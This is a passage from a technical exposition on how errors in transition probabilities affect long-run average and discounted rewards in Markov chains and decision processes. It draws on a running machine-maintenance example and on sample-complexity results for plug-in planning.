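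Ortner's 2024 note derives Cho and Meyer's result from the gain bound. If the reward is 1 in state j and 0 elsewhere, the gain is μ(j). The bias of j then exceeds the bias of another state i by μ(j) τ(i, j), which is the average reward per step multiplied by the expected number of steps from i to j. Substituting the span of this bias into the gain bound gives Cho and Meyer's result. Ortner's proof also removes their requirement that every state be reachable from every other in both chains.

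Slow travel between states thus makes a chain sensitive. Abbas and colleagues compare a ring, where each state leads only to itself and its two neighbors, with a star, where every trip passes through a central state. In a ring of 100 states with probability 1/4 of moving each way, the trip to the opposite side takes 5,000 steps on average. The condition number for the largest change in any state's share is 25, and it grows in proportion to the size of the ring. In the star, the condition number does not depend on the number of states, because every state can reach every other in two steps.

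Kemeny's constant combines the passage times into one number, the expected number of steps from state i to a target state drawn at random from the stationary distribution, with zero steps if the target is i itself. This sum, Σ μ(j) τ(i, j) over all j ≠ i, is the same for every i. For the machine under hard running, it is 2/7 × 5 = 10/7 from the working state and 5/7 × 2 = 10/7 from the failed one. Hunter (2012), in *The Role of Kemeny's Constant in Properties of Markov Chains*, recounts that Snell offered a prize in his 1975 textbook for an intuitive reason why the starting state makes no difference. Ortner's formula for the bias provides a reason. If every state gives a reward of 1, the sum is the negative of state i's bias, up to a constant, and equal rewards give every state the same bias.

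Hunter also bounds the l1 distance between the two stationary distributions by Kemeny's constant times ε. (Some authors add 1 to the constant to count the return to i when the target is i itself.) For the machine, the bound is 0.143 and the actual distance is 0.110. Ortner states Hunter's bound with an extra factor of one half, which would make it 0.071, below the actual distance, but Ortner's own proof supports the version without that factor. *Generalized inverses of Markovian kernels* (2012) mentions that when Hunter first derived the bound, nobody had recognized its constant as Kemeny's.

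Kemeny's constant can be far too pessimistic for large chains. In a 101-state chain that draws every next state from the same distribution, the starting state matters for only one step, but Kemeny's constant is 100 because a particular target state takes a long time to reach. Hunter shows that the constant is at least (n − 1)/2 for any chain with n states, which is 50 here.

An ergodicity coefficient avoids this problem. It uses the deviation matrix, whose (i, k) entry is the expected number of visits to state k, starting from state i, in excess of the long-run average. The coefficient is half the largest l1 distance between two rows of this matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the rewards gives the bias, so the coefficient is the largest possible span of the bias when rewards lie between 0 and 1. It is 1 for the chain that draws each state independently. *Processing Network Controls via Deep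 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that no smaller condition number can bound the l1 distance between the original and new stationary distributions for every change to the chain.

For a planner with known rewards, the span of the bias can be smaller still. Suppose a worker moves between two workshops about once in a thousand days. The ergodicity coefficient is large because the worker's location today affects their location for years afterward. If both workshops pay the same, the bias is zero and errors in the probabilities of moving do not affect the gain.

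### Which probabilities matter most

Even with the best condition number, the bound depends only on the size of the largest row error, not on where the errors lie or whether they cancel. Suppose the model halves both the failure probability of hard running, from 0.2 to 0.1, and the repair probability, from 0.5 to 0.25. The modeled machine fails half as often and stays broken twice as long, so it still works 5/7 of the time and has the same gain. The largest row error is 0.5, for which the bound allows the gain to differ by up to 3.57.

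Abbas and colleagues show that even when a given change is scaled toward zero, the ratio of a condition-number bound to the actual change generally stays above 1. They instead substitute the update formula into itself repeatedly to get a series. The first term is the gain-difference identity with μ in place of μ-hat. For the file with a failure probability of 0.15, the first term is 0.510, the first two terms add up to 0.547, and the exact difference is 0.549.

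In the first term, each probability's effect on the gain, per unit of change, is the share of time spent in the row's state multiplied by the difference in bias between the next states. Under gentle running, raising the failure probability by 0.01 lowers the gain by about 10/11 × 14.545 × 0.01 = 0.132 per step. Lowering the repair probability by the same amount lowers the gain by about 0.013, because the machine is in the failed state only 1/11 of the time. An engineer who has time to measure only one of these probabilities accurately should measure the failure probability.

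Thiede, Van Koten and Weare (2014), in *Sharp Entrywise Perturbation Bounds for Markov Chains*, bound the relative changes in the long-run shares of time spent in each state, and their bounds remain valid for large errors. When the probability of moving from i to j increases and the probability of staying in i decreases by the same amount, the sensitivity of the most affected share is between 1/(2Q) and 1/Q, where Q is the chance that the chain, starting from i, reaches j before returning to i. The change therefore matters little if the chain would soon visit j anyway, but it can shift a great deal of time to j if the chain would otherwise almost never get there.

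Thiede and colleagues cover errors of a known size by computing each Q from a table of lower limits on the transition probabilities. For hard running with a failure probability between 0.15 and 0.2, their bound limits the change in the share of time spent in any state to a factor of 1.33. The failed state's share actually changes by a factor of 1.24.

The main example is a particle on a ring-shaped landscape with two valleys separated by two peaks. The particle usually moves downhill and rarely crosses from one valley to the other. All eight condition numbers in a survey by Cho and Meyer grow exponentially with the number of points on the ring, but many of the sensitivities to individual transition probabilities remain bounded. Errors in the probabilities of moving from a peak to a neighboring point have little effect on the long-run share of time the particle spends in each valley, while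 adding a small probability of jumping directly between the valleys can change it greatly.

Passage times alone do not show this difference. Thiede and colleagues quote an exact formula by Cho and Meyer that multiplies each error by the time spent in the affected state, and a simpler bound that drops this factor. At a peak, where the particle spends almost no time, the simpler bound is exponentially too large. But relative changes do not always matter to a planner. Doubling the share of time spent in a state visited once in a million steps barely changes the gain unless that state brings a huge reward or penalty.

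### Why the discounted bound grows

In discounted problems, the best-known result of this kind is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced to study exploration in reinforcement learning. Lobel and Parr, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. With correct rewards, the discounted values of one policy under the two models differ by at most

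γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

The usual proof bounds the error one step at a time. A wrong row misplaces at most ε/2 of the probability, and each unit of misplaced probability changes the expected value by at most 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible value of any state. The same error can occur at every later step, which adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying the bound by 1 − γ, to compare it with a reward per step, removes only one of these factors, so the bound still goes to infinity as γ approaches 1.

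At γ = 0.99, hard running has a value of 718 from the working state, while the file with a failure probability of 0.15 gives 773, a difference of 54. With rewards of up to 10, the simulation lemma allows a difference of up to 4,950, although no policy can have a value above 1,000.

Lobel and Parr point out that the proof can misplace more than the entire probability. They track instead how much the two distributions over states still overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap, so after t steps at least (1 − ε/2)^t remains. This leads to the bound

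1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)),

which is 832 for the machine. Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound holds for all processes with the same ε and γ. As in the average-reward case, the loss from choosing a policy in the wrong model is at most twice the bound for a single policy.

The remaining gap between 832 and 54 arises because the simulation lemma allows for the effect of a wrong next state to last forever. The machine is soon repaired, and its prospects are then the same whether or not it failed, so a wrong next state changes the value only by the difference between working and failed. The discounted counterpart of the gain-difference identity accounts for this and gives the bound γε sp(V) / (2(1 − γ)), where V is the policy's vector of discounted values under P. For the machine, sp(V) is 14.2 and the bound is 70.

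If the policy has a constant gain, all its discounted values grow at the same rate as γ approaches 1, and sp(V) approaches sp(h). Multiplying the discounted bound by 1 − γ then gives an average-reward bound of ½ ε sp(h) in the limit, which is finite for any fixed process.

The quadratic growth in the simulation lemma does occur in some processes. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) describes a chain with a rewarding state and an unrewarding one. An error in the probability of staying in the rewarding state changes the value by about that error divided by (1 − γ)², provided that this probability is above γ and the chain also tends to stay in the unrewarding state. Under these conditions, the chain usually stays in the same state for longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps, the period that receives most of the discount weight. For a fixed chain, the growth is no longer quadratic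 once γ is high enough.

Lobel and Parr's worst case is more extreme. One model has a state with reward 1 and a state with reward 0, and each state leads only to itself. In the other model, the rewarding state leads to the unrewarding one with probability ε/2. The gain from the rewarding state is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, however small ε is. The average-reward bound still holds if we use the bias from the second model, where the gain is constant. The span of that bias is 2/ε, the expected time before the reward stops, so ½ ε sp(h) equals 1 for every ε.

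## When a small error changes which states can be reached

As in Lobel and Parr's pair of models, two nearly identical transition tables can give the same policy very different gains, because the gain is not a continuous function of the transition probabilities. This can happen when an entry changes between zero and a small positive number, since the zeros determine which states the process can reach.

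### How the gain can jump

Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, describe a process with two states. The first state gives no reward and leads to the second with probability p at each step. The second gives a reward of 1 per step, and the process never leaves it. Starting from the first state, the process takes 1/p steps on average to reach the second, so the gain is 1 for every positive p, however small. At p = 0 it never reaches the second state, and the gain is 0. Solan (2000), in *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games*, uses the same example with p = 1/n. As n grows, the transition probabilities converge to those at p = 0, but the gain stays at 1.

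For a positive p, the evaluation equation gives the first state a bias of −1/p relative to the rewarding state, because the first state misses 1/p in reward during an average wait. The span is therefore 1/p. Replacing p with zero creates a row error of 2p, so half the row error times the span equals the change in gain, 1, as in Lobel and Parr's case.

The perturbation bound therefore still holds, but whether an error counts as small depends on its size relative to p, the probability of leaving the first state. An error of 0.0001 in that state's row is harmless if p is 0.1, but can remove the only transition out of the state if p is 0.0001.

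The bound holds for every policy that is unichain under P, whatever P-hat is, so the gain of such a policy is continuous at P. In a finite process, a policy's gain can therefore jump only at a transition model that gives the policy two or more recurrent classes. In the example, this happens at p = 0, where neither state leads to the other.

With a fixed discount factor γ, the value of the first state falls smoothly to zero with p, without a jump. Multiplied by 1 − γ, this value is γp/(1 − γ + γp). For p = 0.001, the product is 0.09 at γ = 0.99 and 0.91 at γ = 0.9999. As γ approaches 1, the product's rise from zero becomes steeper and, in the limit, becomes a jump.

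### A rare failure missing from the model

Suppose an owner has a second machine and can run it at full or half load. Each step at full load earns 1 but has a 0.001 probability of destroying the machine, after which it earns nothing forever. Each step at half load earns 0.5 and never destroys the machine. The planner's table wrongly gives full load a zero probability of destruction.

In the planner's model, full load has a gain of 1, which is 0.5 more than half load. Its real gain is 0 because the machine is certain to fail eventually, so the owner loses the 0.5 per step that half load would have earned. A row error of only 0.002 is enough to cause this loss because the bias of an intact machine under full load is 1,000, its expected output before it fails.

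The loss takes a long time to appear. Over T steps, full load really earns 1,000 × (1 − 0.999^T) on average.

| Steps | Full load, predicted | Full load, real | Half load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 632 | 500 |
| 1,595 | 1,595 | 797.3 | 797.5 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Half load overtakes full load only at 1,595 steps. For an owner who will scrap the machine after 1,000 steps, full load is the better of the two fixed policies, and a planner using the faulty table chooses it. With the correct table, an average-reward planner would choose half load and lose 132 units of expected output. This is partly a fault of the average-reward criterion, which gives no weight to 1,000 units of output followed by endless zeros. A gain of 0 poorly describes a machine that runs for 1,000 steps on average, unless the owner needs it for much longer.

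With a fixed end date, the best plan uses half load until 693 steps remain, then full load. A failure forfeits all the remaining reward, so a 0.001 chance of failure outweighs the extra 0.5 per step only while more than 500 units of reward remain. Over 1,000 steps this plan yields 654. Plain value iteration on the correct table follows the same logic and selects full load for the first 693 sweeps, so a planner that stops after 500 sweeps returns full load even though its table is right. The usual stopping test does not help, because the value of the intact state eventually rises by 0.5 per sweep while the value of the destroyed state stays the same, so the span of the changes never falls below 0.5.

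A planner with discount factor γ chooses full load under the correct table whenever γ is below 1/1.001, or about 0.999. At γ = 0.99, full load is worth 91 under the correct table and 100 under the faulty one, while half load is worth 50. Omitting the failure then doesn't change the choice, but only because discounting gives little weight to the later steps, where the failure matters.

The assumption that a destroyed machine stays destroyed forever also depends on a zero in the table, the probability that somebody replaces it. If this probability is actually r per step, full load has a gain of r/(r + 0.001), which exceeds 0.5 when a replacement takes less than 1,000 steps on average. With r = 0.01, the gain is 0.909. A planner whose table includes the failure but omits the replacement would choose half load and lose 0.409 per step, so a wrong zero can make a planner too cautious as well as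 too bold.

### Errors that keep the same transitions

Solan proves that the best long-run average reward changes continuously with the transition probabilities as long as the set of possible transitions stays the same. The theorem is about two-player games, and a Markov decision process is such a game in which only one player has a choice. If a sequence of transition tables converges to the true one, and each has zeros exactly where the true table does, then the best average reward from every starting state converges to its true value, even in multichain processes.

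The reason is easiest to see in a formula by Freidlin and Wentzell for chains in which every state can reach every other. *Perturbed Markov Chains* (Solan and Vieille, 2018) bases its analysis on this formula. The share of time spent in state s is proportional to a sum with one term for each way of choosing one outgoing transition from every other state so that all the resulting paths end in s. Each term is the product of the chosen transitions' probabilities. For the first machine under hard running, the sum is 0.5 for "working" (the repair probability) and 0.2 for "failed" (the failure probability), so the shares are 5/7 and 2/7.

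With n states, each product has n − 1 factors. If every probability is off by a factor of at most 1 + r, each sum is off by a factor of at most (1 + r)^(n−1). This bound does not depend on the sizes of the probabilities, so it applies equally to slow and fast chains. But it does not cover a change from zero to any positive probability, because the relative error is then infinite.

*Marginal Values of a Stochastic Game* (Attia, Oliu-Barton and Saona, 2024) restates Solan's bound using r, the largest relative error among transitions between different states. With n states, the best gain changes by at most 4nr/(1 − 2nr) times the largest reward, if 2nr is below 1. For two states and errors of one percent, this is 8.3 percent of the largest reward, whether the process changes state every second step or once in a million. The bound also applies to each policy separately, so the planner loses at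 most twice that amount. Because r excludes the probability of staying in the same state, a transition table that wrongly sets this probability to zero causes no jump if its other entries are nearly right.

Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proves similar results for parity objectives, where success depends on which states a run visits infinitely often. When the players take turns, an optimal strategy with one fixed action per state stays nearly optimal under any slightly different transition table with the same zeros. If the zeros differ, the probability of success can jump from 0 to 1 even in a Markov chain. Chatterjee argues that assuming the same zeros is often realistic, because an engineer typically knows which variables of a system can change at each step and only has to estimate how often they do. This argument is convincing for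 software and digital circuits, but less so for machinery, which can break in ways nobody has listed.

The original and altered models need not give zero probability to exactly the same transitions, since a new transition may be too rare to matter. Solan and Vieille therefore require small relative errors only for frequent transitions. They start from a chain in which every state can reach every other, and find the group of states that the chain leaves least often in the long run. A transition counts as frequent if, under either its old or its new probability, it occurs at least a small, fixed fraction as often as the chain leaves that group. If the relative errors of all frequent transitions are small enough, the share of time spent in each state stays close to its original value.

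In one of their examples, state 1 leads to state 3 with probability δ and otherwise to state 2, and both states always lead back to state 1. The altered chain can also move from state 3 to state 2, with probability η. With δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the share of time spent in state 3 changes by only 0.05 percent of its original value, because the chain is rarely in state 3 and soon leaves state 2 anyway. Cho and Meyer's bound, which uses only passage times and the row error, allows a change of up to 20 times the original value.

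The theorem is more useful for showing which errors matter than for calculating their effect. Its bound contains a constant that depends on the number of states and exceeds 10^11 for ten states. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that omits the second machine's failure, because a destroyed machine never returns to work.

Another example by Solan and Vieille shows that when exits from a group of states are rare, a small error in their probability can greatly change long-run behavior. A process alternates between states a and b, moves from either of them to c with probability η, and returns from c with probability λ. In the long run, it spends λ/(λ + η) of its time in a and b together. If λ is 0.001, this share is 100 percent for η = 0, 91 percent for η = 0.0001 and 9 percent for η = 0.01. In all three cases, the process divides its time in the group equally between a and b, so a record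 made inside the group can describe daily operation accurately and still be almost useless for predicting the long run.

### Why guarantees for discounted cost do not carry over

Similar problems arise when the state is continuous, such as a position or a temperature. *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) studies planners that minimize discounted cost using a model that approaches the true one. One set of sufficient conditions for the best discounted cost to converge is that the cost is bounded and continuous, the set of actions is compact, the true model varies continuously with the state and action, and the approximate models converge weakly to the true model. Weak convergence here means that the expected value of every bounded, continuous function of the next state converges, even if the current state and action shift slightly as the models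 converge.

Kara, Raginsky and Yüksel (2020), in *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control*, show that these conditions are not enough for average cost. In their counterexample, a point starts at 0 on a line. It never moves in the true model, but moves 1/n to the right at each step in the nth approximate model. The cost is the point's distance from 0, up to a maximum of 1. All the conditions hold, and there are no decisions to make. The true average cost is 0, but in the nth approximate model the point reaches 1 after n steps and the cost stays at 1 from then on, so the average cost is 1 for every n.

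With a discount factor of 0.9 and n = 1,000, the total discounted cost in the approximate model is only 0.09 out of a possible 10, because discounting makes later costs negligible. When costs are averaged instead of discounted, an error that recurs at every step can add up without limit.

Kara and colleagues restore continuity by adding a condition called uniform ergodicity. It requires the distribution of the state to approach its long-run form at a common rate from every starting state, under every stationary policy, in the true model and all the approximate ones. We can then choose one number of steps, for all models and policies, after which the average cost so far is close to the long-run average. Small model errors have small effects over a fixed number of steps, so the long-run averages of the true and approximate models must also be close.

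The first machine meets a simple sufficient condition, which is that every transition row gives the same state at least some fixed probability. Here the state is "working" and the probability is 0.5. Wang and Atia's process fails this condition as p approaches zero, since its settling time grows like 1/p.

Under uniform ergodicity, the real cost of the policy computed from the approximate model also approaches the best possible cost. But with weak convergence, the policy must satisfy the optimality equation in every state, including states never visited in the model. In an example by Kara and colleagues, the process stays at −1/n and 1/n in the approximate model, while the real process goes to 0 and stays there. A policy can be optimal in the model from a given start and still choose an action at 0 that costs 3 per step, when the best action there costs nothing. Value iteration records a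 best action for every state, but a linear program gives unvisited states a zero share of time and leaves their actions open, so the user has to choose them separately.

For finite processes, Kara and colleagues need only the unichain condition, which agrees with the perturbation bound. The later *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) still treats average cost separately and adds two sets of assumptions for it. Either set ensures that the average-cost optimality equation holds.

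### Checking the zeros

A zero in a transition table may mean that the transition is impossible, that nobody has observed it yet, or that someone rounded a probability of 0.0004 to three decimals. Zeros need a separate check because one that measures only the size of the row error treats all three cases as nearly the same.

Observation can rule out a missing transition only down to a certain probability. If a transition has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n trials of the same state and action is (1 − p)^n, which is at most δ once n reaches ln(δ)/ln(1 − p). *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) uses this threshold with p set to the smallest positive probability in the process. If the second machine fails with probability 0.001 per step at full load, its owner has a 37 percent chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 steps. Being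 95 percent sure of seeing one takes 2,995 steps, which would destroy three machines on average.

No amount of data can show that a probability is exactly zero. A failure with probability 0.0001, for example, would go unseen in the owner's 2,995-step test 74 percent of the time. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) notes that statistical guarantees over unlimited time require some prior information about the chain. Its own method needs only a lower bound on the smallest transition probability. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) gives the first algorithm that estimates the best gain of an unknown decision process with guaranteed accuracy and confidence, and it also needs this bound. The bound has to come from knowledge of the system, and the guarantee holds only if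 the bound is correct.

The planner can at least test whether a doubtful zero matters by replacing it with a small positive number, reducing the other entries of the row to match, and recalculating the gain. If the gain barely changes, the zero is harmless. For full load, any positive probability of destruction lowers the gain from 1 to 0, so this entry deserves an engineer's attention. The test cannot reveal a state missing from the table.

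Replacing every zero probability with the same small number does not make this check unnecessary. Suppose the planner's model has a probability f that the machine is destroyed, under either full load or half load, and the same probability f that a destroyed machine returns to work. The machine then works half the time under either policy. Whatever the value of f, the computed gain is 0.5 for full load and 0.25 for half load, so the planner still chooses full load.

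## Planning on a model estimated from data

A planner without a transition table can build one by counting. It counts how often each action was taken in each state, N(s, a), and how often each next state followed, N(s, a, s'). The estimated transition row is

P-hat(s' | s, a) = N(s, a, s') / N(s, a).

The planner then solves this model as if it were exact. Statisticians call this plug-in planning, and control engineers call it certainty equivalence.

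Suppose the owner of the first machine tries hard running, gentle running and repair n times each. Let q and f be the estimated failure probabilities of hard and gentle running, and m the estimated repair probability. Setting the two computed gains equal shows that the planner chooses gentle running when

4q − 5f > m.

With the true probabilities, the left side is 0.55 and the right side is 0.50. The sampling error in the difference has a standard deviation of about 2/√n, which is 0.2 for n = 100, four times the true lead of 0.05. A normal approximation gives these results:

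| Trials of each row | Chance of choosing hard running | Average predicted gain | Average real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 7.43 | 7.22 |
| 1,000 | 21% | 7.29 | 7.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 7.27 | 7.27 |

The owner needs about 4,300 trials of each row to be 95 percent sure of choosing the right policy. But a wrong choice does little harm, because the two policies perform almost equally well. With 100 trials, the average loss is only 0.05 per step.

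### Why the predicted gain is too high

With few trials, the predicted gain is on average higher than the real gain, and even higher than the best possible gain of 7.273. This happens because the planner picks the policy with the highest estimate, and overestimated policies are more likely to be picked.

*Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this with a single state and two actions whose rewards both average zero. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, each estimate from n samples is correct on average and has a standard deviation of 1/√n. But the larger of the two estimates averages 0.56/√n, even though both actions are worth zero.

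The estimate for a policy fixed in advance has a much smaller bias. With 100 trials of each row, the bias is below 0.01 for both of the machine's policies. Some bias remains because the gain is a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities. Mannor and colleagues prove for discounted problems that this bias shrinks like 1/n, while the standard deviation shrinks only like 1/√n.

They measured both effects using the records of a mail-order company, which decided at each mailing date which customers to send a catalog. The data contained 164 million observations of 1.72 million customers. The model had 64 states, based on how recently a customer had bought, how many items they had bought, and the average price. The discount factor was 0.98 per mailing period.

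Mannor and colleagues treated the model estimated from all the data as the truth and first estimated the value of the company's existing policy from each of 250 subsamples of about 657,000 observations. The true value was $28.54 per customer. The estimates averaged $28.65, so the bias was negligible, but they varied noticeably, with 95 percent falling between $26.59 and $30.49.

They then computed an optimal policy from one percent of the data, about 1.6 million observations, and evaluated it on the rest. The value predicted from the small sample was too high by about 6.3 percent of the true optimum, which was $33.59. With 20 percent of the data, the prediction was still 1.6 percent too high, and the policy's value was 0.9 percent below the optimum.

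Evaluating the policy on a separate validation sample removes the selection bias, because errors in that sample did not influence the choice of policy. It does not improve the policy, and it leaves fewer observations for planning, so the owner must trade off a better policy against a more reliable forecast of its value.

### How many samples are enough

The loss bound for arbitrary model errors is proportional to the span of the bias. Random errors do less harm because they do not all push the gain in the same direction. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, were the first to analyze how the loss of average-reward plug-in planning depends on the number of samples. They assume known rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator that draws n independent next states for each state-action pair.

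For a fixed policy, the starting point is the gain-difference identity, g-hat − g = μ-hat (P-hat − P) h. In state s, sampling changes the expected bias of the next state by about √(Var(s)/n), where Var(s) is the variance of that bias under the true row. Var(s) can be as large as sp(h)²/4 in a single state, but not in every state at once. Squaring the evaluation equation and averaging with the stationary distribution μ gives

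Σ μ(s) Var(s) = Σ μ(s) [2(r(s) − g) h(s) − (r(s) − g)²] ≤ sp(h).

The typical error in the gain is therefore of order √(sp(h)/n), not sp(h)/√n. The full proof takes more work because the identity weights the states by μ-hat instead of μ. Zurek and Chen handle this by applying the identity again to the difference, which leaves smaller and smaller terms.

The planner's own choice is harder to analyze because it depends on the same samples. If the true and estimated models are both weakly communicating, the loss is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

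√( (sp(h*) + sp(h-hat*) + 1) / n ),

where h* is the optimal bias in the true model and h-hat* is the optimal bias in the estimated one. With S states and A actions, a loss of at most ε thus takes about SA (sp(h*) + sp(h-hat*) + 1)/ε² samples in total.

The second span is inconvenient because it is unknown until one has the data, but an example by Zurek and Chen shows that it cannot be dropped. In the essential part of the example, with n = 1,000, state A gives a reward of 0.501 per step and leads to state B with probability 0.001. In B, the agent can stay forever for a reward of 0.5 per step, or receive nothing while trying to return to A, which succeeds with probability 0.001 per step. The best policy stays in B, and its bias has span 1.

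There is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 trials of A include no departure. A then appears to be permanent, with a slightly higher reward than B. If the trials in B include at least one successful return, the planner gives up a reward of 0.5 per step to reach A. In reality, the process keeps falling back to B and spends half its time there with no reward, so the gain is 0.2505. The planner makes this mistake in about 23 percent of datasets. If there was exactly one successful return, the estimated model has a bias span of 501.

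Zurek and Chen construct such a process for every n above 10, always with a true span of 1 and a loss of at least 0.2. Therefore, no bound that depends only on the true span can hold for plain plug-in planning. More data solves the problem for any one of these processes. In the example, the chance of seeing no departure is below 0.01 percent after 10,000 trials of A.

Newer work gives a guarantee without the estimated span. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, plain plug-in planning loses at most

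54 √( D ln(24 S³A/δ) / n ),

where D is the diameter of the true model. The planner does not need to know D. It must choose a policy that is bias-optimal in the estimated model, meaning that it has the best bias among the policies with the highest gain. The A-and-B example does not contradict this bound, because its diameter equals n.

Their lower bound shows that the dependence on D is right. For given S, A and D, some processes require on the order of SAD ln(SA/δ)/ε² samples from any method that fixes its sample sizes in advance. But the guarantee, with its constant of 54, can require far more samples than are needed. For the first machine, with rewards divided by 10 and D = 5, it ensures the right policy with 95 percent probability only after about 770 million trials of each row, although 4,300 are enough. The theorem describes how the required number of samples grows, but it is a poor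 guide to how many an owner should collect.

### Planning with a shorter horizon

In the A-and-B example, the planner goes wrong because it gives up a large reward now for a tiny advantage that seems to last forever. A discount factor of 0.99 would prevent this, because an extra 0.001 per step would then be worth at most 0.1 in total, less than the 0.5 the planner loses by trying once to leave B. The planner would therefore stay in B whatever the samples are.

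*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains this benefit as protection against overfitting. With a discount factor γ of 0, the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward in every state, so errors in the transition table cannot affect it. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under at least one possible transition table. For γ close enough to 1, there are at least A^(S−2) such policies, provided the highest reward is not available in every state. A planner with a larger γ selects from a larger set of policies, so noise can mislead it more easily.

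Let γ_eval be the discount factor of the real objective, R the largest reward and |Π| the number of policies that can be optimal at the planning discount factor γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in discounted value is at most

R (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) √( ln(2SA|Π|/δ) / (2n) ).

The first term is the loss from planning for the wrong objective, and it falls as γ approaches γ_eval. The second term is the loss from sampling error. It grows with γ and shrinks with more data, so the best γ rises as data accumulate.

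Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random processes with ten states, two actions and γ_eval = 0.99. They estimated each model from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps. The best planning discount factor increased with the number of runs, but its average stayed below 0.65. Choosing the discount factor by cross-validation, which plans on part of the data and evaluates the policy on the rest, came close to the best fixed choice for each amount of data. However, a model built from a small validation set may contain too little randomness and make a short-sighted policy look good.

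This bound is useless for an average-reward planner. Multiplying it by 1 − γ_eval gives a bound on the loss per step, but as γ_eval approaches 1, the first term approaches R for every γ, and no policy can lose more than R per step. A bound based on the span is more informative. If some policy with the highest gain has bias h* and the same gain from every starting state, then planning with discount factor γ in the true model loses at most (1 − γ) sp(h*) per step. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, also uses properties of the rewards and transitions to bound the loss from a short horizon in an accurate model.

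No amount of data removes this cost. For the first machine, a planner with discount factor γ chooses gentle running when

4q − 5f > m + (1 − γ)/γ.

The extra term always favors hard running, so discounting only makes the right choice less likely. At γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the true lead of gentle running from 0.05 to 0.04. Below γ = 20/21, the planner chooses hard running even with perfect estimates. A shorter horizon reduces the influence of real long-run advantages as well as false ones.

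Balancing the discounting error (1 − γ) sp(h*) against the sampling error √(sp(h*)/n) suggests a horizon 1/(1 − γ) of about √(n sp(h*)). Zurek and Chen (2026) prove that a horizon of this kind gives the best possible dependence on the span, up to a constant factor. But setting it requires knowing an upper bound H on the span in advance, and no general method can estimate the span to within a constant factor from a reasonable number of samples.

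*Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) avoids this requirement by using the data to choose the horizon. Its method tries horizons that are powers of two between √n and n. For each one, it solves the estimated model and calculates a lower bound on the real gain of the resulting policy. The bound is 1 − γ times the lowest estimated state value, minus a penalty that grows with the span of the estimated values. The method returns the policy with the highest lower bound, which also serves as a cautious forecast of that policy's gain.

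Another approach avoids storing a model. Lee, Bravo and Cominetti (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring*, combine anchored value iteration with fresh samples at each stage. Their method also needs no prior knowledge and stops by itself, but the number of samples grows with the square of the span.

| Method | Samples for a loss of at most ε, up to logarithmic factors | Needed in advance |
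|---|---|---|
| Plain plug-in planning | SAD/ε² | Nothing |
| Discounted plug-in planning with a tuned horizon | SAH/ε² | A bound H on the span |
| Horizon chosen from the data | SA(sp(h*) + 1)/ε² | Nothing |
| Lee and colleagues' method without a stored model | SA sp(h*)²/ε² | Nothing |

The optimal span never exceeds the diameter and can be far smaller, so when the owner knows neither, choosing the horizon from the data is the safest option in theory. The owner can also use a record to build an uncertainty set around P-hat for a worst-case planner. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the number of samples needed for this depends on two spans, one for the nominal model and one for the worst case.

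### Errors that more data do not remove

All these guarantees assume that the planner's states match the real ones and that the transition probabilities stay fixed. If several real states share one entry in the table, the counts can converge to a model whose errors lead the planner to choose poor actions.

Suppose a working machine is really either fresh or worn. A fresh machine never fails, but at each step it becomes worn with probability 0.5. A worn machine fails with probability 0.5 when run hard and 0.05 when run gently. Each step of repair makes the machine fresh again with probability 0.5. The rewards are still 10 for hard running and 8 for gentle running.

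An experienced operator runs the machine hard while it is fresh and gently once it is worn. This is the best policy, with a gain of 7.5. The operator's log records the machine only as "working" or "failed", and it shows no failures from hard running because the operator never runs a worn machine hard. As the log grows, the estimated failure probabilities per step converge to 0 for hard running and 0.05 for gentle running, so the planner chooses to run the machine hard all the time. It predicts a gain of 10, but the real gain is 6.667, lower than both the operator's 7.5 and the 7.333 from always running gently.

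The values that the estimates converge to depend on how the operator chose actions while the record was made. If the operator had chosen between hard and gentle running by coin toss at each step, the estimated failure probabilities would have converged to 0.323 for hard running and 0.032 for gentle running. The planner would then have chosen gentle running, but it would have predicted a gain of 7.515 instead of 7.333. With the correct states, each row converges to the true probabilities under any policy that keeps trying the action, and the operator's policy affects only how many samples each row gets. A row that the operator rarely used stays inaccurate for longer, and a row that the operator never used has no estimate.

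Recording new data under the chosen policy helps. Under constant hard running, a quarter of the working steps end in failure, so the estimated failure probability for hard running rises from 0 to 0.25 if the planner uses only the new data for that row. The predicted gain becomes 6.667, which is correct, and the planner switches to gentle running. It still cannot find the operator's policy, because its table has no state for wear.

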